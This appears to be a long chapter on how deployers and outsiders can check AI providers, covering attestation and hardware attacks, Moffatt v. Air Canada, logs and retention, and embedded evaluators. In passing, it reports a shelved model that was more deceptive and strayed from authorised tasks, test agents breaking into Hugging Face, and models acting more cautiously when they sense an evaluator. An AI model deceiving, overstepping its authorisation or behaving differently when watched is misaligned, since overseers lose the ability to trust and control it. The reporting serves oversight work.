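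Mistakes in the software are another risk. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

### Hardware that signs for its software

*Attestation* takes much less computation. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read or alter it. When software loads, the processor calculates a code from it, called a *measurement*, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Before sending a message, the user's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of software it accepts. If they match, the device encrypts the message so that only that software can read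 it.

Large models also need graphics processors, so the check has to include them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server that supplies two signed reports, one from its Intel processor and one from its NVIDIA graphics processor. The graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% for this kind of protection on NVIDIA's H100, compared with FlashProve's 72-fold overhead. However, this protection ties the provider to particular chips.

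Attestation could also settle billing disputes. If the attested software counts the reasoning tokens and signs the total, the provider can't change the number afterwards. Hoque and colleagues conclude that reliable token counts need this kind of link to the computation. The customer would still need someone to inspect the software, because a wrong total from a faulty counter would also have a valid signature. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, also distinguishes identifying a program from establishing that it is correct.

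### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, the best-known consumer system of this kind, in June 2024. An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute servers, which run on Apple's own chips. Apple designed these servers to delete a user's data after replying and to prevent its own staff from logging in and reading it.

Apple records the measurement of each version of the server software in a public log to which it can only add entries. Before sending a request, the iPhone checks that the server's signed measurement is in the log, and doesn't use the server if it isn't. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has approved can decrypt it, then sends it through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.

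An ordinary user can't tell whether the logged software protects her privacy, so Apple publishes it for independent researchers to examine and provides tools for running it on a Mac. If Apple secretly directed one user's phone to a server running unlogged software, the phone should reject the server, but every phone would accept a logged version with a flaw until a researcher found the problem. Users also have to trust Apple's chips and the iPhone software that performs the check.

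The system mainly protects privacy. Attestation only shows which model answered if the measurement includes the weights, or if the measured software checks the weights before using them.

### The attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks on trusted execution environments that use a small device placed between a server's memory and its socket. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both attacks work because the processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way each time. An attacker can therefore learn from repeated patterns or redirect the processor to the wrong data. TEE.fail could extract the keys that sign attestations, which would let a dishonest operator produce a valid signature for software that wasn't running.

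No software update can fully fix this, because the encryption is built into the processor. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* still described the weakness as present in current systems. As a partial remedy, it proposes that an organisation vouch for the hardware, in addition to the manufacturer's signature.

The attacks require someone to open the machine, and cloud companies guard their data centres. This is reassuring if the provider rents its servers from a cloud company with no reason to help it cheat, but much less so if the provider owns the data centre, because the company under suspicion then controls physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that its security model treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but assumes the company won't tamper with the running machine.

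### The committed model and the advertised one

Even a perfect proof shows only that the provider used the model it committed to. If the provider committed to a smaller model from the start, every proof would still be valid. If Sable's weights are published, anyone can calculate its commitment from the public files and compare it with the provider's. If the weights are secret, the customer needs evidence linking the commitment to the advertised product. For example, an outside evaluator could collect proofs while testing the model. If the airline's replies later come with proofs for the same commitment, the airline knows it is using the model the evaluator tested.

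A proof also does not show that the model behaves well. If the model invents a refund policy, the provider can still prove that the advertised model produced the false policy. A proof covers only the text the provider received and returned, so the passenger would still depend on the airline to learn what it had changed.

### What providers offer now

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users cannot currently check that a reply came from the model the developer names. FlashProve's code is public, but Anthropic tested it on Meta's model and does not supply proofs with Claude's replies. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, is therefore too optimistic for Claude users, though the article's summary calls the work "intermediate progress".

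Anthropic has also described a system that uses trusted hardware to protect customers' data on its servers. In that design, a server that holds the encryption keys decides which machines to trust. Anthropic says it is exploring versions in which other parties would validate the code and run their own key servers. Without those changes, the design protects data better against intruders than against Anthropic itself.

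Attested servers have reached consumers mainly through phones and messaging apps. Meta announced a system for AI features in WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced one for some features on its Pixel phones that November. These systems protect the user's data but don't verify a bill. A company that wants attested answers from a chatbot can rent protected graphics processors from a cloud company and run a published model on them. It then counts its own tokens, but it can't use closed models such as Claude and GPT this way.

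## What a deploying organisation can log, test and demand

An airline, hospital or bank that rents a closed model can't prove what ran on the provider's servers, but it is still responsible for what its chatbot tells users.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case of a company being held responsible for its chatbot's answers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out requests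 made after travel.

Moffatt bought tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied for the discount on 17 November. On 5 February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

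Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never submitted them.

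The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had carelessly given inaccurate information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found all of this proved and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The ruling makes two $10 slips in its arithmetic, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the discounted outbound fare, so the damages seem to be $20 too low.)

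Rivers's finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care suggests that a deployer should be able to show that it compared its chatbot's answers with its own rules and corrected the errors it found. His reasoning does not depend on the kind of chatbot, which may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. However, a small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, giving the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used.

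### A procedure for deployers

1. List every layer between the user and the model, who controls it and when it last changed. Faults can arise in the layers between the model and the final reply, so the list should include the search index, memory, filters and the software that displays the answer. Where the provider controls a layer, the list should name someone there to contact.

2. Request a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one. OpenAI's documentation lists versions such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but it also lists some newer models, including gpt-6-astra, without a date. A dated name doesn't freeze the provider's filters or added instructions.

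3. Build a fixed test set from real cases, such as past questions, complaints and corrections by staff, with names removed. Each case needs a correct answer and a written rule for what counts as a failure. For every policy, the set should include the exceptions, such as a passenger who asks for a bereavement fare after flying. It should also include questions the chatbot was never meant to answer. In Andrews, in *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar*, a software executive cites Stanford research in which legal AI tools made more errors than their developers had reported, partly because testers asked questions outside the tools' intended subjects.

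4. Rerun the set after each change to the model, the system prompt, the search index or the company's policies, and once a month even if nothing seems to have changed. The cases should go through the whole product, because a test of the API alone would miss an outdated page of fare rules. If a policy changes, the correct answers need updating first. Some cases should block a release on their own. A hospital's assistant that fails to send a patient with chest pain to emergency care isn't ready, whatever its average score.

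5. Log each input and output from the first day. The record should include the text the user saw, the documents the software fetched, the settings, the provider's message identifier, and the versions of the model and system prompt. Anthropic's training material for organisations warns that nobody can fill gaps in the record later.

6. Have staff read a random sample of conversations, as well as those that users complained about. Complaints miss wrong answers that users believed. At 60 random conversations a week, reviewers would take about five weeks to reach the 299 needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of conversations.

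7. Decide in advance who receives reports of wrong answers, who can switch off a topic and who contacts the provider. That person should also search the logs for other users who got the same answer. Air Canada's employee passed on the fault so that the airline could update its chatbot, but other passengers may have read the same advice and bought tickets.

### A fall from 95% to 92%

Suppose the provider releases a new version and the airline runs its 500 test cases on both. The old version answers 475 correctly (95%) and the new one 460 (92%). If the airline treats the two runs as independent samples, it divides the difference by its standard error:

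*z* = (0.95 − 0.92) / √(2 × 0.935 × 0.065 / 500) ≈ 1.92

The result falls just short of the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 5.4% of the time. An airline that stopped there might install the new version.

But both versions answered the same questions, so the airline can compare them case by case:

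| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 455 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 5 | 20 |

Only 25 results changed. If the versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be an improvement as a decline, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would happen only about 0.4% of the time. This calculation, an exact form of *McNemar's test*, gives the airline good evidence that the new version is worse on these cases.

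As with matched pairs of passengers, comparing case by case helps because the two versions mostly fail on the same cases. If the new version had broken 35 cases and fixed 20, the totals would still be 475 and 460, but chance would produce such a split about 6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 92%, the airline would need about 1,060 cases per version if it treated the results as independent samples, but only about 430 if it compared them case by case and they changed as they do in the table.

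A chatbot's answers vary, so some results would change even if the airline ran the same version twice. Those changes should be equally likely in either direction, which the test already allows for. Running every case five times would give each a steadier score, but the sample would still be 500 cases, not 2,500.

The airline also has a list of the 20 cases that got worse. If 14 of them concern refunds after a death, it can keep the old version for that topic or add the missing rule to the system prompt. It should then test the correction on new cases, since a prompt adjusted to fix those 14 will probably do better on them than on new questions from passengers. A fall of three percentage points is worth fixing at scale, because at 10,000 questions a day it means about 300 more wrong answers daily.

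### What the providers' logs contain

Organisations can buy staff accounts for a chatbot service such as ChatGPT Enterprise, or build their own chatbot on an API, as the airline does. The staff accounts come with the most detailed logs.

OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes a log for API customers that records administrative events, such as new API keys, failed logins and changes to settings. It doesn't contain prompts or replies, and Anthropic's equivalent log also leaves out users' interactions with the model. If the airline doesn't save its passengers' conversations, it can't recover them from these logs.

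| Log | Contains | Leaves out | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API audit log | Administrative events | Prompts and replies | No guaranteed period |
| ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs | Messages, model, tools used, links cited | Hidden reasoning | 30 days |
| Anthropic's activity feed for API customers | Administrative events | Prompts and replies | 6 years |
| Claude Enterprise chats and files | Messages and uploaded files | Content that users have deleted | The organisation's chosen period |
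| Microsoft Copilot audit log | User, time, files opened, model version | Text of messages | 180 days by default |

OpenAI designed the ChatGPT Enterprise logs so that customers can add to the record but not alter it, but a customer who needs them for more than 30 days has to keep downloading them. Elastic, whose software collects such logs, publishes a list of their fields. The list has fields for the text of each message and whether it came from a temporary chat, but none for hidden reasoning.

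According to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, Claude Enterprise customers can retrieve chats, files and transcripts of sessions in products such as Claude Code. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* states that session transcripts leave out the model's reasoning and the definitions of its tools. In sessions on a user's own computer, a marker also replaces the system prompt, so an investigator could see that Claude edited a file but not the full instructions it was following. Anthropic records activity only from the day a customer turns on the API. It also offers a simpler download that covers 180 days of events but leaves out the titles and content of chats.

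Microsoft's Copilot audit log records the model's name, version and publisher, and which files Copilot opened to write its answer. The file records would help a bank find out whether an outdated document had caused a wrong answer. However, the version is Microsoft's own label. The log identifies messages only by number, but administrators can view the text through Microsoft's separate data security tool.

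For chatbots that customers build with Copilot Studio, Microsoft also logs changes to the chatbot itself, which could help show when a fault began. But the log excludes some channels, and Microsoft lists a Microsoft 365 licence for each user as a prerequisite, which an airline won't normally provide to its passengers. Before relying on this log, the airline should hold a test conversation through its public website and check that it appears in the log.

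An API customer may also be able to learn when the provider's staff read its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a record that eligible customers can request. Each entry arrives within two business days and gives the time, the department, a reason and the message's identifier, but not the employee's name. The airline can tell which passenger was involved only if it logged the identifier that came with each reply. The record leaves out automated scans. Anthropic's own software creates the entries, and a signed log, now in beta, lets customers check that nobody has altered them since, but it would not reveal a viewing that the software failed to record.

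### Zero data retention

Under *zero data retention*, the provider does not store prompts or replies once it has answered. Customers have to request this exception. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these logs can include conversations.

Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep conversations flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise. A bank may therefore have to choose between the newest model and zero retention, though it can turn retention on for one project and leave it off for the others. Anthropic offers American hospitals a separate arrangement under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate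 deletion, and it covers only some features.

OpenAI still offers zero data retention for its most advanced models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that some misuse becomes visible only across several conversations, and describes automated checks that look for such patterns without letting OpenAI's staff read the text. The conversations stay in storage that the deployer controls, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem. The deployer then investigates from its own records, so it has to keep data under this form of zero retention.

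Zero retention, under which the provider keeps no record of conversations, benefits users. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs in 2025, the order did not cover API customers with zero retention. But zero retention also leaves the deploying organisation's log as the only copy of a conversation. When Claude Code users complained in 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny could look up five of their sessions because the company still had the records. An airline with zero retention could send the provider its own log, but the provider would have no record to compare it with.

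For most deployers, the best arrangement is probably zero retention at the provider and a limited log of their own. This moves the privacy risk to the deployer, because a thief can steal the airline's log and a court can demand it. The airline must therefore decide how long it needs the text. After the conversation, it was 86 days before Moffatt sent the screenshot and 15 months before the ruling. If the airline had deleted conversations after 30 days, this one would have been gone before it saw the screenshot. One compromise is to keep conversations until the usual complaint period has passed, or longer if there is a dispute, and then delete the text but keep the version history and test results.

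### Staff and customer privacy

Patients may tell a hospital's chatbot things they would not want its software engineers to read. The hospital can store names separately from conversations, let only a few reviewers link the two, and record each time they do. Anthropic's compliance interface logs every query, so an organisation can check who has looked at its staff's chats.

Staff have less privacy than the product's design may suggest. ChatGPT Enterprise logs mark temporary chats, so an employer can evidently collect those too. When a Claude Enterprise user deletes a chat, the organisation can still see that the chat existed but can no longer retrieve its content. This protects employees who typed something personal, but also those who want to hide a mistake. Anthropic advises organisations that must keep such chats to copy them to their own archive before they are deleted, so the text remains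 available after an employee deletes the chat. An employer that does this should tell its staff.

A deployer can't avoid these duties with a clause that makes users responsible for what they type. Moerel and Storm, in *Data subjects as controllers*, quote a European task force on ChatGPT that rejected such clauses, because a company that opens a chatbot to the public should expect people to enter personal data. They also describe the Hamburg data protection authority's view that deployers should answer people's requests about a chatbot's inputs and outputs, which means a deployer with logs has to be able to search them by person.

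### Terms worth asking for

A contract can give the deployer some of the information it can't collect itself. OpenAI's standard terms grant part of it:

| Worth asking for | What OpenAI's standard terms grant | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | An email if an update materially reduces functionality | Smaller changes to the model, filters or added instructions |
| Lasting zero retention | Written notice in advance if OpenAI withdraws it for a model | A right to keep it |
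| Audit rights | Policies and compliance information once a year; audits at the customer's expense | Audits of the quality of replies |
| Incident reports | Notice of personal data breaches "without undue delay" | Faults that only make answers worse |
| Checkable bills | Charges based on usage as OpenAI calculates it | Evidence for the token count |

The first and last rows come from a June 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement. Under the clause in the first row, a fall from 95% to 92% on refund questions might not count as a material reduction, and OpenAI would initially decide whether to send the email. A better clause would require notice of any change to the model or to the instructions and filters around it, and keep the old version available for, say, 60 days. The airline could then run its test set on both versions before switching.

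OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* sets the audit and breach terms. It allows audits only as far as data protection law requires them, and only under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could therefore examine how OpenAI protects passengers' data but would have no clear right to ask why the assistant had started inventing refund rules.

The airline should ask for the start and end dates of any fault that affected its traffic, and the identifiers of the affected requests. When Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, a list of identifiers would have let a deployer find the users who made those requests and correct any mistakes in the replies.

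A provider's other documents may also override a negotiated promise. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, take priority over a customer's agreement if the two conflict. A customer with special terms should therefore ask OpenAI to agree in writing that those terms prevail. The deployer should also watch for later changes. Andrews reports that the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies in February 2024 that loosening their privacy commitments without proper notice could be unlawful.

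A large bank may be able to negotiate all of this, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the standard terms. The clinic can still compare providers' terms before choosing one, or run a model with published weights on its own machines. It could then keep the same version for as long as it liked and decide what to log, but it would also have to secure and maintain the system.

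## What only the provider can see, and how outsiders check its account

A bank that gets all of these contract terms still sees only its own traffic. The provider sees everyone's, so only the provider can count rare harms. Suppose a chatbot encourages a dangerous diet in one conversation out of 100,000. An outside tester would need about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and only if the test questions resembled what real users write. On a service with ten million conversations a day, the fault would occur about 100 times daily. The provider could estimate its frequency from stored chats if it had a way to recognise the harmful ones.

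Outsiders can check some claims about a provider's filters more easily than others. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a new filter cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks on a Claude model from 86% to 4.4%. An outsider can test that kind of claim by inventing attacks. The filter also raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. To check that figure, an outsider would need a sample of real conversations and a way to switch the filter off.

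Providers also test changes on some of their users. Before the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, OpenAI could compare people who had the new version with people who had the old one. Users normally don't know which group they are in. If two of them get different replies, they can't tell whether the difference comes from the experiment or from the chatbot's usual variation.

### Counting conversations without reading them

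Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies conversations in bulk:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details. A passenger's chat might become "user wants help with a claim for lost luggage".
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
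3. Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few conversations or accounts, and Claude checks the descriptions again for private details.
4. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, which Anthropic's staff can browse without opening a transcript.

Web and mobile app development was the largest category in a million conversations from the Claude app, at just over 10%. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts all used similar prompts, a pattern that neither a user nor a deployer could have seen.

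The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. Anyone could build a similar tool and test it the same way. But nobody outside Anthropic can run that test on the million real conversations, or find out how many small groups Clio dropped.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is OpenAI's largest published study of this kind. It used a model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, and found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. An outside estimate by Zao-Sanders in *Harvard Business Review* earlier that year had instead ranked therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI, based on online forum posts. Forum posts show which uses people find worth discussing, so OpenAI's sample is the better guide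 to how common each use is.

Outsiders can check part of the OpenAI study. The researchers published the instructions they gave the classifying model and compared its labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Outsiders cannot see the study's sample, which excluded deleted chats and users who had opted out of training. People who discuss a divorce or an illness may be more likely to delete chats or opt out, so the true share could be higher than 1.9%.

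The figures on distress are even harder to check. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represented roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

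OpenAI warned that such rare events are difficult to measure. Suppose 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag

0.0007 × 0.8 + 0.9993 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0016

or 0.16% of all users, more than twice the true rate, and nearly two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. An outsider who doesn't know how often OpenAI's detector makes each kind of mistake can't correct the published figure. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, complained in *The New York Times* that the company had also given no figures for earlier months. Without them, nobody outside could tell whether the problem was growing.

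A provider's reports of misuse raise the same difficulty. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Security researchers objected that the report contained none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records.

### The privacy objection

Some users will object to all of this analysis. A person who tells a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts has not necessarily agreed to let a program label her as suicidal, and the label is sensitive even if no employee reads the chat. A summary can also identify someone if the facts are unusual enough. Clio's results aren't always anonymous, because Anthropic lets some safety staff trace suspicious groups of chats back to accounts.

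The companies can reply that they have to look for harm, and that counting summaries intrudes less than having staff read transcripts. That is a good argument for aggregate counts, but a weaker one for anything that can be traced to a person, because the user's protection then depends on access rules she can't inspect. A rule that drops small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it can also hide the rarest harms, which only the provider is in a position to find.

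### The release that OpenAI shelved

Some of the most important evidence concerns models the public never uses. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

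No customer could check this, because no customer had the model. The decision is still some evidence that OpenAI takes its tests seriously, since a company has little reason to invent a failure that delays its own product. It does not show whether the standard is high enough, or how comfortably the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed before its release in November. To judge that margin, an outsider would need the test questions, both models' results, the pass mark, and confirmation that OpenAI had not changed the pass mark between the two tests.

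### Whether outside tests are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that outside tests alone can't support a rigorous audit. A chatbot accepts so many inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and the results depend heavily on those guesses. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would make a bad answer more likely, and so find failures far more efficiently than by trial and error. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further to see whether it has harmful abilities that it normally doesn't show. But the weights don't show how the company chose its training data or what its own tests found, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the company's documents too.

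Cen and Alur value outside tests because a reply is something the system actually did, so an auditor can attribute it to the system with certainty, whereas documents and code show what the company set out to build. Outside tests also expose no trade secrets, cost less, and still work after the developer changes the technology. Cen and Alur therefore treat them as the minimum that every auditor should get. They accept that such tests can't establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, but they think full access to a company's development process is often unnecessary. The disagreement is mainly about how often an auditor needs more than the minimum.

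An incident in July 2026 strongly supported Casper and colleagues' argument about timing. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, but its point still holds. It matters less to the airline, which only uses finished models.

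Another finding weakens the case for outside tests of finished models. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employee. A reply is still evidence of what the system did, as Cen and Alur say, but it may only show how the system treats that kind of tester. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the effect harder to spot.

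During the Claude Code faults of 2026, users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it, which supports Cen and Alur's view on detection. Finding the causes required inside access, as Casper and colleagues would have predicted.

One weakness of outside tests is that a provider that sees the questions in advance can prepare answers to them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial that avoided this problem. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a Gemini model without showing Google its questions. Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI, and attested hardware enforced the secrecy on both sides. The trial still required some trust in Google, because the company controlled part of the process.

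### The offer to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies place outside evaluators inside their offices. Evaluators at Anthropic would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary details, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

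Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including Stephen Casper. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They say AI companies should not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. They also want evaluators protected against retaliation, such as lawsuits or a loss of funding after an unwelcome report.

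The letter allows redactions, within a time limit, to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is the difficult item. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) quotes a person who had dealt with the companies as saying that their most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks. Two other people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies feared that an evaluator might take secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

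*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It does require new firms to submit reports for its approval while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

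An evaluator with an employee's access could learn things worth a great deal to a competitor, so the fear of leaks is reasonable. It justifies letting the provider cut details from a report, but not letting it approve the conclusions. A new firm that needs Anthropic's approval to publish does not have the editorial freedom that Amodei offered in September.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it can't make all its safety information public because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers, so it wants evaluators to see that information and report their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator about anything the public reports leave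 out.

### What OpenAI's first evaluators may do

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations taking part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

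The terms fall short of the letter in some respects:

| The letter's condition | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, data and records; no access to staff discussions on Slack, an office messaging tool |
| Candid one-to-one conversations with staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list |
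| Publication of findings and evidence, with narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |
| Openness about the terms of the evaluation | Apollo can explain publicly what it could not assess and how redactions affect its conclusions |

Another rule covers what employees tell the evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI power over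 what Apollo can publish, most of all when nobody wrote the facts down.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism and adds that evaluators learn what they have overlooked by talking to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

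For chatbot users, what the evaluators assess matters as much as the terms of the assessments. OpenAI says these first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use. As announced, none of the four covers ChatGPT's routing, advertising or parental alerts. Even if every evaluator got all the access it wanted, the assessments would not help a parent find out why an alert never arrived.

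### How independent the evaluators are

A company chooses its embedded evaluators unless a statute requires otherwise, and an evaluator may want to be chosen again. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, can't stop evaluators' hope of future access from influencing their reports. The standard's employment check also overlooks recent jobs at the company and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how money and staff connect many of the forum's twelve members to the AI industry and to the same charities. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

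These ties give readers reason to be careful, but they don't show that any evaluator has changed a finding. METR has published at least one report that was awkward for its host, about how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR credits the report with raising worries across the field.

Sharing an office with a company's staff can weaken auditors' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. But he also warned that auditors who go for drinks with the staff every Friday will find it hard to criticise them. Companies could lower that risk by rotating auditors, though each new team would need time to get to know the company.

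Government testers don't depend on invitations for their income, but they face other pressures. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent within the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The British government's institute had to rely on a company's goodwill, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September.

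### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work at an AI company, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they could run from outside. OpenAI's consumer terms have barred users from extracting output automatically and from bypassing safety measures. Using a script to ask the ChatGPT app 299 questions could break the first rule, and testing whether a filter works could break the second. The most likely penalty is losing the account. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its image generator reproduced film stills.

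*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue researchers who test its system in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would not suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

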